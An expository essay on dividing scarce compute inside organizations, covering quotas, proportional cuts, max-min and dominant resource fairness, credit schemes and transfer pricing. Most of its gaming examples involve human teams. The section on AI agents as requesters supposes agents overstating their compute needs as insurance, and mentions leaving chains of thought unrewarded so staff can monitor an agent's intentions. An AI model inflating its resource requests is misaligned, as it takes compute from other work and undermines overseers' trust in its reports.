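# Dividing Compute Inside an Organization: Quotas, Internal Prices and Auctions

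## Why do units ask for more compute than they need?

An organization allocates compute by dividing a shared stock of processors among the groups that want to run programs on them. The organization may be a company, a university or a national research service. Most of the processors are accelerators, chips that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A *unit* is a team, division or AI agent that requests compute. The *centre* is the office or program that owns the stock and sets the rule for dividing it.

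An organization's stock of compute hardly changes over the months in which a unit plans its work. *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company's present supply reflects choices he made in 2024 and that Google plans two to three years ahead. A unit that runs short this quarter can usually get more chips only if another unit gets fewer. The centre has to choose between them, and it relies largely on what the units tell it. An *inflated request* overstates how much compute a unit can use, how long the unit needs it, or how much the work is worth.

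### One hundred chips and three units

Suppose the centre owns 100 chips and three units want them. Unit A can use 60 chips, each worth $9 an hour to it. Unit B can use 50, each worth $6 an hour, and Unit C can use 40, each worth $4.

| Unit | Chips it can use | Value per chip (dollars an hour) | Best division | Value obtained (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 9 | 60 | 540 |
| B | 50 | 6 | 40 | 240 |
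| C | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 150 | | 100 | 780 |

The units could use 150 chips between them, so somebody goes short. The centre gets the most value by serving the highest-value work first: A gets everything it can use, B gets the 40 chips left over, and C gets none. The total is 780 dollars an hour. No other division does better, since moving a chip from A to B loses 3 dollars and moving one from B to C loses 2. (The example assumes that what a chip is worth to a unit is also what it is worth to the organization. A team may well care about its own project more than its employer should.)

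The centre could work out the allocation from the table in a minute, but it has to get the numbers in the second and third columns from the units.

### What the centre cannot see

Economists call a fact private information when a good decision depends on it but only one party can observe it. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides several hundred thousand accelerators among teams at Google, and their paper *Quota Marketplace* describes private information on both sides. The people who allocate chips at company level know the business goals, but they often do not know how urgent a request is, how many chips it will really use, whether the work could run in another location, or how it ranks against the team's other requests. The engineers know all this about their own workloads, but they cannot see how their project compares with those of other divisions.

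A centre can investigate whether units need what they request, but this takes staff time and can delay allocations. For *FAIR-Compute* (2026), Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues interviewed seven organizations that run, fund or oversee British research computing. Operators told them that an allocation review takes roughly 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC, the national service for theoretical physics and cosmology, assesses about 67 applications a round. It judges the science and the case for the computing separately, and applicants wait months for a decision.

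Even an honest unit may not know how much compute it needs. One director told Zachariadis and colleagues that the science a project yields is "poorly correlated" with the allocation units it uses, and most users lack the expertise to predict the relationship. So some requests are too large because the unit guessed badly, and to outsiders these look much like deliberately inflated ones.

### Shortages in 2026

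Inflated requests would matter little if there were enough chips for everyone. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026), reprinted in full by The Star, describes how Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, noticed that Gemini, the company's main AI model, could not tell from photographs of a board game who was winning. He wanted to work on the problem, concluded that he would never get the compute for it inside Google, and left to found a company. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the reporters that "inside Google, every TPU has three suitors", because the search and cloud businesses want the same chips as the AI lab. Google responded that a "rigorous, ongoing process" directs compute to its most important priorities.

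Some of the competition for compute comes from outside the organization. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026) reports that Google agreed to supply Anthropic, a rival AI developer, with five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, has since said that frontier research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, gets compute before the cloud business does, and that Google forgoes short-term revenue as a result, though he didn't say how much.

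Even when a lab as a whole has priority for compute, teams within it can still run short. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid 2.7 billion dollars to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams less than two years later that the company had cut its compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Nvidia's research teams also run short, although the company sells the chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, that his team's main complaint is that it wants higher limits, and that the chief executive sometimes has to tell him the chips are already sold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described allocating GPUs there as "pain and suffering".

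These accounts show that chips are scarce and that people compete for them, but not that anyone overstated a need. Several of the people who talked to Bloomberg had also left Google to start companies, which may affect how they remember the queue. Sivan and colleagues do make the connection, writing that scarcity "inevitably drives participants toward strategic behavior". They offer this as the premise of their design and do not measure it, but they have watched Google's teams ask for chips, and the example makes it easy to see why the premise should hold.

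### Quantity, duration and value

*Quantity* is the simplest thing to inflate. The centre might respond to excess demand by cutting every request in the same proportion. Honest requests total 150 chips when only 100 are available, so each unit would get two thirds of what it asked for, and C would get about 27. If C asks for 80 instead of 40, requests total 190 and C gets 42, more than it can use. The value C gets from its chips rises from 107 to 160 dollars an hour, but the organization's total falls from 667 to 602 because C's extra chips come from units that would have done more with them. A and B can see this too, and their best response is to inflate their own requests.

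*Duration* matters when a unit reserves chips for a set period. Say A books its 60 chips for ten hours and finishes in six. In the remaining four hours, B could have used ten more chips and C could have used 40, for work worth a total of 220 dollars an hour, so the padding costs the organization 880 dollars. Computing centres call this walltime padding, where walltime is the running time a user declares for a job. Zachariadis and colleagues heard about it from operators and in a survey of only ten people, mostly people who run or fund clusters, and they advise centres to treat padding as permanent.

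*Value* is the hardest to check. If the centre serves units in order of the value they report, C can claim that its chips are worth 10 dollars each and get 40 chips, leaving 60 for A and none for B. The total drops from 780 to 700. In real organizations, few people state a value in dollars; they argue for their projects instead. Dai said that Google researchers who want more compute now often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because such work makes more sense to the leadership. Catanzaro credits "better storytelling", among other things, for the added support his team's models have received inside Nvidia. Neither describes a false claim, but a centre that allocates compute by persuasiveness encourages units to work on their presentation, and it has little means of telling good projects from well-presented ones.

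A unit that is unsure how much compute a job needs, or for how long, will round up, because asking for too little can ruin the job while asking for too much does not. Errors in requests therefore don't cancel out. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) builds this asymmetry into its model of a shared cluster, in which each user privately knows the value, duration and size of its job. A user who understates the size or duration gets too little compute or time to finish, so the job yields nothing and the user still pays, whereas a user who overstates them can still finish the job.

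### Insurance, and rewards that ignore cost

Units round up their requests as insurance, and they ask for too much when holding a spare chip costs them less than the chip is worth elsewhere. Let *p* be the chance that a unit will need one more chip, *v* the chip's value if it does, and *c* the cost to the unit of holding it. The unit gains by asking whenever *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, but the centre wants it to ask only when *p* × *v* is greater than the chip's value elsewhere. Suppose A would need a spare chip one hour in ten, making it worth an average of 0.9 dollars an hour to A, against 4 dollars in steady use at C. If holding the chip costs A nothing, A still gains by asking for it.

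The chance of running short also depends on the centre's past behaviour. In 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work, Dai said in the report carried by The Star. He did not say that researchers responded by hoarding, but a unit that has lost chips it was counting on has good reason to hold a reserve the next time, and these reserves make everyone else's shortage worse. Sivan and colleagues write that Google's older allocation processes also relied on central reserves of chips, which were kept ready for new needs but badly underused.

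Units also ask for too much because researchers win promotion and reputation for results, while the chips behind those results usually appear on somebody else's budget. Suppose A also has a backlog of minor experiments that could occupy 30 more chips at a value of 1 dollar each. If the centre judges A on results alone, A does best to ask for 90 chips and not reveal how little the last 30 would add, even though each of those would have been worth 6 dollars at B. Ordinary record-keeping does not expose this. Zachariadis and colleagues found that research clusters almost universally record occupancy, meaning the resources a job reserves, rather than utilization, the useful work it does with them, so a reserved chip counts as busy even when it sits idle.

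Some managers also want a bigger unit for its own sake, because size brings rank.

### What a good rule would have to do

A rule is *strategy-proof* when no unit can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, so a unit doesn't need to guess what the others will report. The proportional cut is not strategy-proof, and neither is serving units by reported value with no check and no payment, because C gained by lying under both.

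Strategy-proofness is easy to achieve on its own. If the centre ignores all requests and gives each unit a third of the chips, no unit has a reason to lie, but the centre ends up with 633 dollars an hour instead of 780. The hard part is using what the units know without rewarding them for misreporting it.

*Efficiency* has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a division is Pareto efficient if no other division would make some unit better off without making another worse off. This rules out leaving chips idle when some unit could use them, but it still allows the division that C obtained by lying about value, with 60 chips for A and 40 for C, because B can gain only at the expense of A or C. In the strong sense, a division is efficient if it produces the greatest total value, and only the division worth 780 does. A centre that owns the chips and cares about the organization's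 output wants efficiency in the strong sense.

Fairness has many conflicting definitions. The usual one in computing is max-min fairness, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible without giving any unit more than it asks for. All three units in the example can use more than a third of the stock, so max-min fairness gives them a third each, and the centre gives up 147 dollars an hour as a result. Companies often use a weighted version, in which a unit's fair share depends on its importance to the business.

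Small details can determine whether a rule is strategy-proof. Dominant resource fairness, a rule for dividing several resources at once, has been proved strategy-proof on the assumption that resources are infinitely divisible. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) shows that the rule is no longer strategy-proof when it allocates whole tasks. Two users with identical tasks get two tasks each if they are honest, but a user who reports a multiple of its real need can get three tasks' worth of resources while the other gets one. Repeated allocation gives users more ways to manipulate a rule. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) examines a standard method that adjusts to demand as it goes and does very well with honest users. In simulated games of 1,000 rounds, strategic users learned to exploit the adjustment, and much of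 the value was wasted.

### Who holds the chips, and which job runs next

People use "allocation" for two different decisions. Long-term allocation determines how much compute each unit holds. In the part of Google's fleet that still works the traditional way, administrators decide this every quarter or half-year, using forecasts that Sivan and colleagues consider highly questionable. Scheduling determines which job runs next and on which machines. Software does this continuously, using rules such as "first come, first served" or backfilling, which runs a short job on free machines while a larger job waits for enough of them.

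In a quarterly planning round, units are tempted to exaggerate how many chips they need and how much their project matters. When they submit a job to a scheduler, they mostly have to state how long it will run, so they are tempted to pad that estimate. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, since a unit with exactly the right quota, the fixed amount of compute that the centre lets it use, can still pad every job it submits. Planning and scheduling can also overlap. Google's newer system recomputes who gets which chips about once a minute, so it sets each team's share at close to the speed of a scheduler.

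### When the unit is an AI agent

An *AI unit* is one whose requests come from an AI agent or a group of agents. Such units now exist at the frontier of the industry. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, discussed Google DeepMind's work in a podcast episode that the lab released on 19 November (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, he said that agents steer part of the lab's compute, and plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model themselves. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, adds that the lab has not disclosed what share the agents control.

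Most economic remedies for inflated requests rely on the requester valuing money. A manager charged 5 dollars per chip gives up the chips worth less than that, because the charge reduces a budget or a bonus. An AI agent gets no bonus, and its aims come from its training and instructions, so a charge will change its requests only if one of these has made it treat spending as a cost. An agent told to find the best-performing model design, with no instruction about compute, is like a research team judged only on results. It may also request extra chips as insurance, since failing for lack of chips still means failing its task. Even if the agent is indifferent to the price of a chip, a hard limit on its credits, an internal currency that buys only compute, would still restrict what it can run.

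The centre has some advantages with agents that it lacks with people. It writes an agent's instructions and may be able to read the reasoning behind a request. Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind deliberately avoids rewarding agents' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they write out before acting, during training. DeepMind hopes this will keep the reasoning candid and let staff review an agent's intentions before it acts. If that works, the centre can see some of the information that would otherwise be private to the unit. The published accounts don't include how often staff read the reasoning.

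## What happens when a central office sets quotas?

The most direct way to divide a short supply is for the centre to judge the requests itself and hand out quotas.

### Ranking projects at Amazon

Amazon's retail business began centralizing its allocation of GPUs during a shortage in 2024. Early that year, some employees waited months for GPUs and could not launch their projects, according to a DatacenterDynamics report based on internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Throughout the second half of the year, the business was short of more than 1,000 P5 instances, servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, even though Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is a major buyer of GPUs. In July 2024, Amazon started Project Greenland, a central program with a software platform for sharing GPUs among teams. Since 2025, every request for GPU capacity has had to go through it.

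A team that applies for GPUs at Amazon must have approval for its project, be ready to start, and say when it expects the benefits. Amazon's Greenland platform ranks requests on several factors, including how complete the team's data are and the financial benefit per GPU. In its guidelines, Amazon describes GPUs as "too valuable to be given out on a first-come, first-served basis". Greenland tracks how much each project uses its GPUs and shares idle servers between teams. Amazon can also take GPUs back from an approved project if another is expected to bring greater benefits.

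Amazon found 15 to 30% of its allocated GPU capacity idle, according to its job advertisement for the Greenland team, *Senior Technical Program Manager, GenAI/ML GPU Orchestration Service, Alloy Greenland*. Teams held chips in separate pools and could not keep them all in use when demand dipped or a job finished early.

In the example of the three units, ranking the units accurately by value would put A first and B second, and give the best total of 780 dollars an hour. But benefit per GPU is an average over a whole request, so a request with a high average can still include chips that add very little. Suppose A adds its backlog of minor experiments (30 chips at 1 dollar an hour each) to the request for its main work. It now asks for 90 chips worth 570 dollars an hour, or 6.33 dollars a chip, which is still above B's 6. A gets its 90 chips, B gets 10, and the total drops to 630 dollars an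 hour, even though every figure A supplied was true.

The central office also can't easily check a forecast against the result. Amazon estimated in 2024 that its AI investments had "indirectly" contributed 2.5 billion dollars, and its retail business had more than 160 AI projects under way. If the company can trace the gains only indirectly and for all the projects together, it will struggle to tell which team exaggerated. Knowing that they may lose their chips later discourages teams from exaggerating somewhat, but it also gives them a reason to keep the chips looking busy, because usage records show whether a chip is running without measuring the value of its work.

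DatacenterDynamics credits Greenland with ending the shortage, but Amazon's spokesperson said it ended because AWS had added capacity. Neither account gives the number of idle chips before and after, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how much the ranking helped.

### Cutting every request in proportion

A central office that doubts its own judgement of projects can use a formula instead. The obvious one is proportional rationing, which cuts every request by the same percentage. C gained under this rule by padding its request. To get all 40 chips it can use, C has to request at least 73.3, which lowers the total from 667 dollars an hour to 618.

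The other units would probably raise their requests too. Against C's new request, A has to ask for 185 chips to get its 60. B then has to ask for 258 to get its 50, C for 296, and A for 831. The requests never settle, because the three units want 150 chips in total and the stock is only 100. If the centre refuses any request larger than the whole stock, all three units end up asking for 100 chips and getting 33.3. The centre has then divided the chips equally, for a total of 633, without learning what each unit needs.

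Economists have studied the same problem in supply chains, where retailers order from a manufacturer that cannot fill every order. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) showed that a broad class of rationing rules leads retailers to order more than they need. Other rules make honest orders the best policy, but none of those maximizes the retailers' total profit. Switching to a rule that encourages honesty can even leave the supplier and the retailers worse off, so the paper warns against treating truth-telling as a goal in itself. The example shows how this can happen. Cutting honest requests proportionally yields 667, more than an equal split, because C needs fewer chips than A and its work is also worth less. The division stays the same if all three units inflate their requests by half, so the loss comes from units inflating by different amounts.

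Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, tested how much people inflate their orders by paying subjects to play two retailers under proportional rationing. The subjects inflated their orders much less than they would have in equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own order. They came closer to the prediction with repetition, though they might never have reached it. Cui and Zhang (2018), in *Cognitive hierarchy in capacity allocation games*, found that orders rise when capacity shrinks, when there are fewer retailers, and when the players are better at strategic reasoning. The best reasoners did not earn the most, apparently because they can overestimate how strategically their rivals think. So a proportional cut may work tolerably for a while among people who are new to it. It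 is unlikely to work well for a few large divisions that compete for scarce compute every quarter, and a centre should not expect AI units to show the same restraint as the human subjects.

Inflated requests also distort the centre's estimate of how much compute to buy. *Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays* found in an experiment that inflated orders set off a reinforcing loop, which left suppliers with excessive capacity, backlogs and costs. An organization that orders chips two or three years ahead based on its units' requests can make the same mistake. If the shortage then ends, the centre grants the padded requests in full, and the surplus chips sit idle.

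### Equal shares up to need

Max-min fairness removes the reward for inflating requests. The centre gives every unit its request or a common cap, whichever is smaller, and sets the cap so that the allocations add up to the stock. In the example the cap is 33.3 chips, and each of the three units gets that amount. If C needed only 20 chips, it would get 20, and the cap for A and B would rise to 40.

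A unit that needs less than the cap already gets all it wants. A unit that needs more gets the cap, and asking for even more doesn't raise the cap, because the rule had already cut the request off at that level. Asking for less than the cap only shrinks the unit's own allocation. *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Sprumont, 1991) uses this argument as the core of its proof and also proves a stronger result. The result applies when people divide a fixed amount of one good, and each has an ideal quantity and increasingly dislikes amounts further from it. The uniform rule is then the only rule that is strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and anonymous, meaning that it treats people alike whatever their names. It coincides with max-min fairness when people together want more than there is.

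Later work has found few alternatives to the uniform rule. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) replaces strategy-proofness with a weaker condition that excludes only obviously profitable lies. The uniform rule is still the only one that satisfies this condition along with efficiency, a mild fairness condition and consistency. Chen (2026), in *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints*, proves a similar result for two to six participants whose shares must also satisfy joint limits.

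Sprumont's result no longer applies if the centre gives up anonymity. The centre can give units weights, for example 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, which changes the shares to 50, 33.3 and 16.7 chips and raises the total from 633 to 717. It can also serve the units in a fixed order, each taking what it needs until the chips run out. The order A, B, C produces the full 780, while the reverse order produces 550. Both methods are strategy-proof as long as the units cannot influence the weights or the order. In practice they will try, lobbying for a larger weight instead of more chips.

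Max-min fairness has another weakness, which the word "strategy-proof" tends to obscure. Sprumont assumes that participants know their ideal quantity and dislike getting more, but a unit that gets chips for free usually doesn't mind a few spare ones. Suppose C uses 20 chips all the time and needs ten more in one hour out of ten. If it asks for 30, it gets them, and A and B drop from 40 chips each to 35. A and B together lose work worth 75 dollars an hour, while C gains an average of 4 dollars an hour. C hasn't lied, since it does want the spare chips. The rule removes the reason to ask for more than a unit wants, but a unit can still want chips that would be worth far more elsewhere.

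### Several resources at once

Computing jobs need processors, memory, storage and network capacity in different proportions, so it is not obvious what an equal share means when one unit runs out of memory first and another runs out of processors. One simple rule is to add up each unit's percentages of the resources and make the sums equal. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) explains what is wrong with this rule and proposes a different one, known as DRF. Suppose two units share a cluster with 70 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 70 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first unit's tasks needs 2 CPUs and 2 gigabytes, and each of the second's needs 1 CPU and 2 gigabytes. Equal sums give the first unit 43% of the CPUs and 43% of the memory, so it would do better with half the machines to itself.

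A unit's *dominant resource* is the one of which it uses the largest fraction, and that fraction is its *dominant share*. DRF applies max-min fairness only to the dominant shares. In the paper's example, a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of unit M's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes, and each of unit P's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 gigabyte. An M task uses 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so M's dominant resource is memory. A P task uses 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so P's dominant resource is CPU.

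The scheduler repeatedly gives a task to whichever unit has the smaller dominant share. Psomas (2014), in *Strategyproof Allocation of Multidimensional Tasks on Clusters*, works through the steps:

| Step | Task goes to | M's dominant share | P's dominant share | CPUs in use | Gigabytes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | M | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | M | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 |
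| 4 | P | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | M | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 |

M ends with three tasks and P with two, and each holds two thirds of its dominant resource. The last 4 gigabytes stay idle because the CPUs have run out.

Psomas proves that DRF is strategy-proof by considering the resource that runs out first. To finish more tasks by lying, a unit would need more of every resource its tasks use, including the one that ran out when it reported honestly. But DRF raises all dominant shares at the same rate, so by the time the unit would have stopped if it had been honest, the other units have taken as much of that resource as they would have anyway, leaving none for extra tasks. If M claims its tasks need 2 CPUs each, its dominant share per task stays the same but the CPUs run out sooner, and M finishes 2.25 tasks instead of 3 (the proof allows fractions of tasks).

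The alternatives to DRF are easier to exploit. Ghodsi and colleagues compare it with a market in which each unit starts with an equal part of every resource and trades. In the example, the market uses all the CPUs and memory, while DRF leaves some memory idle. But if P claims to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1, its share of the CPUs in the market rises from 55% to 60%. Under DRF, P gains nothing from the same claim. A scheduler designed only to keep the machines full is even worse. If two units have identical tasks that need more memory than CPU, the scheduler gives priority to the one that falsely claims to need more CPU, because its tasks appear to fit the cluster better.

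Ghodsi and colleagues also report two cases of real gaming. A search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them above a certain level of utilization, such as 80%. Users added busy loops to their programs, which keep a processor working without producing anything. A cloud provider ran data-processing jobs in two stages, called map and reduce, and set separate quotas of slots for each. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they rewrote their map work to run in the reduce slots. Psomas calls such evidence anecdotal, and there is no count of how many users did it. But both tricks take little effort, and a busy loop would work just as well against any central office that withdraws idle GPUs. Under DRF, a busy loop hurts the unit that runs it, because the wasted processor time still counts towards the unit's share.

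*Multi-tenancy in Datacenters* (Stoica and Ghodsi, 2018) reports that DRF became the standard scheduler in Hadoop and Mesos, two widely used systems for running clusters. Twitter ran it on about ten thousand machines. The paper also describes how the schedulers in use could give a department less than its share. If two departments were each entitled to half of a cluster, and one contained two teams that used different resources, that department could end up with a third of each resource and the other with two thirds. A later version of DRF corrects this. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah also extended DRF in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*. Psomas explains that their version allows for weights and that units cannot gain by lying, even if they coordinate. Psomas also shows that when tasks cannot be split, no rule can have all of DRF's main properties unless it leaves part of the division to chance.

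### Lending idle shares and getting them back

Everything so far concerns dividing compute once, but units' needs change from week to week. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) point out in *Karma* that max-min fairness keeps all its good properties only when needs stay constant. Zahedi and Freeman (2026) give an example in *Credit Fairness*. Three units each contribute one chip to a pool for three rounds. Two of them can use two chips in every round. The third can use none in the first two rounds and six in the last. Each therefore wants six in total. If the centre applies max-min fairness afresh in each round, the two steady units get 4 chips' worth of use each, while the third gets 1 and receives nothing extra for the chips it lent in the first two rounds.

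Karma keeps an account of such loans. In each round it guarantees every unit a fraction α of its fair share, if the unit can use it. The remaining chips, and any that units give up, go first to the units that have received least so far. A unit earns credits when others borrow the chips it gave up, and spends credits when it borrows. In the example, with α at zero, the third unit gets all three chips in the last round and everyone finishes with 3. With α at one half, the totals are 3.5, 3.5 and 2. With α at one, they are 4, 4 and 1 again, because the steady units can keep their own chips when the third unit wants its loans repaid. The centre has to choose between a quota that units can count on each week and a fair total over the year.

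Once past use affects present shares, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2022), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, studied a rule of this kind and proved that a unit still never gains by asking for too much, though it can gain by asking for too little. Suppose the central office divides 16 chips each round among the units that have work, keeping their running totals as equal as possible, and each of those units could use all 16.

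| Round | Units with work | Division when all are honest | Division when X hides its work in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | X 8, Y 8 | Y 16 |
| 2 | Y and Z | Y 4, Z 12 | Z 16 |
| 3 | X and Z | X 10, Z 6 | X 16 |
| 4 | X and Y | X 5, Y 11 | X 8, Y 8 |
| X's total | | 23 | 24 |

If X stands aside in round 1, Y builds up a large total. Y then gets nothing in round 2, so Z also builds up a large total, and X has priority over Z when the two compete. X gets one more chip over four rounds this way than by being honest. But if X turns out to have no work in round 4, it finishes with 16 chips instead of the 18 it would have got by being honest.

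Fikioris and colleagues proved that with one resource such tricks can never raise a unit's total by more than half, and that in some cases they can raise it by about 41%. With several resources the limit depends on how differently the units use them. Finding a profitable lie requires knowing everyone's future demand, so they doubt that many users would try. That seems right for a cluster with hundreds of users and unpredictable work. It is less reassuring for three divisions that have seen each other's plans for the year. (Rules that count past use in a unit's favour have the opposite problem: Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, found that they lead retailers to push up sales when demand is low.)

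Zahedi and Freeman asked whether a better system of accounts could return chips to lenders and leave units no reason to lie about their needs. They call a rule credit fair if a unit that has lent chips can claim them back before anyone else gets more than its own adjusted share, which is the chips it contributes plus its credits or minus its debts. In the three-round example, the third unit has lent two chips, so it can claim three in the last round, and everyone finishes with three. Karma is not credit fair for every α. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no anonymous rule can be credit fair, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, although credit fairness can be combined with either of the other two properties. Their own rule, LendRecoup, gives up full strategy-proofness, since a unit that lies cannot gain in the current round but may gain later. On data from a real computing system, LendRecoup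 did about as well as the alternatives or better.

### Rules that ignore value

These formulas all divide chips by number, without accounting for the value of the work done on them. Suppose C makes a discovery that raises the value of its work from 4 dollars a chip to 20. The best division now gives 40 chips to C and 60 to A, for 1,340 dollars an hour. Max-min fairness still gives each unit a third, for 1,167 dollars, because C can still use only 40 chips. The discovery doesn't change the division under DRF either, for the same reason. Karma also makes no adjustment for value. A unit that lends a chip in a quiet week can get one back at the height of a shortage, when a chip may be worth much more, so Karma can do badly when values differ.

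Asking units to state the value of their work on the request form would not help, since any unit short of chips would overstate it if that brought more. A strategy-proof rule that doesn't require units to give anything up therefore has to ignore what they say their work is worth. The centre can set the values itself, through weights or a priority order, but then, like Amazon's committee, it has to rely on forecasts it can't verify. Otherwise it has to make units give something up for the chips they request.

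## What price should a unit pay for shared compute?

The most familiar way to charge a unit for compute is to take money from its budget. A *transfer price* is the price that one part of an organization charges another for a good or service. (Tax authorities use the same term for sales between a company's branches in different countries, which is a separate subject.) The centre wants a price that leads each unit to ask for the chips it ought to have, even if the unit considers only its own costs and benefits.

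### Hirshleifer's rule

Textbooks have long taken their answer from Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing*, he showed that the best price is the good's market price or, if there is none, its marginal cost to the division that makes it. Marginal cost here means everything the organization gives up by supplying one more chip for an hour, including the *opportunity cost*, which is the value of the best alternative use of that chip-hour.

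Using an idle chip has no opportunity cost. Suppose the accountants put the cost of a chip at 2 dollars an hour, of which 50 cents is for electricity the chip draws only while it works and the rest is a share of the purchase price and the building. One night, C is using its 40 chips, B has no work, and A has only its backlog of minor experiments, which would use 30 chips and are worth 1 dollar per chip per hour. The organization has already paid for the chips, so running the backlog costs it only the electricity. At a price of 50 cents, A runs the experiments and the organization gains 15 dollars an hour. At 2 dollars, A doesn't run them and the chips stay idle.

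By day, all three units have their main work to do and the stock is too small.

| Price (dollars an hour) | A asks for | B asks for | C asks for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 150 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 110 |
| 6 | 60 | up to 50 | 0 | up to 110 |
| 7 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Charging the accounting cost of 2 dollars doesn't reduce demand, because every unit is willing to pay it, so the centre still has requests for 150 chips. The right price is 6 dollars, the value of the best work that goes unserved, which here is the work B would do with a 41st chip. At that price A takes 60 chips and B takes the remaining 40, and their work produces the full 780 dollars of value an hour. But B is equally well off with or without its last chips at exactly 6 dollars, so the centre also has to tell it that only 40 are left.

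Companies' published figures for compute spending show its accounting cost, which can differ from its opportunity cost. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was 8.9 billion dollars. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If customers were waiting, the opportunity cost of a research chip was what it would have earned by serving them, which could be far more than its share of the bill. Google is in that position, since it forgoes some cloud sales to put research first. Its cloud revenue still rose 82% in a year, to 24.8 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

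### Market prices and negotiated prices

If the organization can rent chips from outside and rent out its own, units should pay the market price. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) describe "virtual agreement" among researchers that divisions should trade at the market price when the outside market is competitive. Suppose the market price is 5 dollars and the centre charges the same. A and B ask for 110 chips, so the centre rents the ten it lacks. After paying the rent, the organization ends up with 790 dollars an hour, 10 more than it could get from its own chips alone. If the market price is 7 dollars, B drops out, the centre rents 40 chips to outsiders, and the total is 820 dollars an hour.

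An outside market also changes the right price for idle chips, since the centre could have rented them out. Even in a year of shortages, some AI startups have more servers than they can use, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. But a published rental rate is a poor guide if the organization can't trade at that rate. Confidential data may have to stay in-house, a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, and few outsiders want 40 chips for one afternoon.

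Where there is no usable market price, the unit and the supplier can bargain. They know more about the work than the centre does, and the centre only has to set the ground rules. *Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* models divisions that can spend money in advance to make a later trade more valuable. They spend too little because the other side will bargain for part of the gain. Suppose a unit could spend $60 rewriting its software for the shared chips, which would make its work worth $100 more. If the supplier can then bargain for half of the $100, the unit ends up $10 worse off, so it doesn't do the rewrite. Basing the price on cost avoids this problem, but the supplier reports the cost and can exaggerate it.

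### Full cost, and why the rate climbs as users leave

Many organizations use full-cost pricing, in which the centre adds up what the chips, buildings and staff cost and charges each unit in proportion to its use. *Pricing Computer Services* (Mendelson, 1985) cites two surveys in which most computing centres had to recover all their costs this way. Accountants like the method because the books balance and nobody has to estimate the value of anyone's work.

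Suppose the stock of chips costs 350 dollars an hour whether or not anyone uses it. The rate is that cost divided by the number of chips in use, so it goes up when use goes down.

| What happens | Chips in use | Rate that recovers the cost (dollars an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| All chips are busy | 100 | 3.50 |
| A finishes its project; B and C take all they can use | 90 | 3.89 |
| B's project shrinks by ten chips | 80 | 4.38 |
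| C leaves, since its chips are worth only 4 | 40 | 8.75 |
| B leaves, since its chips are worth only 6 | 0 | none |

The organization still pays 350 dollars an hour, and it has lost work worth 400 dollars an hour that the idle chips could have done for little more than the cost of electricity. Accountants call this a death spiral. A real centre would probably get a subsidy before the last user left, but the price would have been wrong long before that. A full-cost price rises as chip use falls, which is the opposite of what Hirshleifer's rule requires.

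Fixed charges can lead people to give up a service even without a spiral. *Summary of Service Department Cost Allocation Methods and Dysfunctional Incentives*, a textbook chapter, describes a university that charges each professor a fixed monthly fee for an office telephone. The fee comes out of a research allowance that also pays for journals and conferences. A professor who gives up the telephone has more to spend on travel, but the university saves almost nothing.

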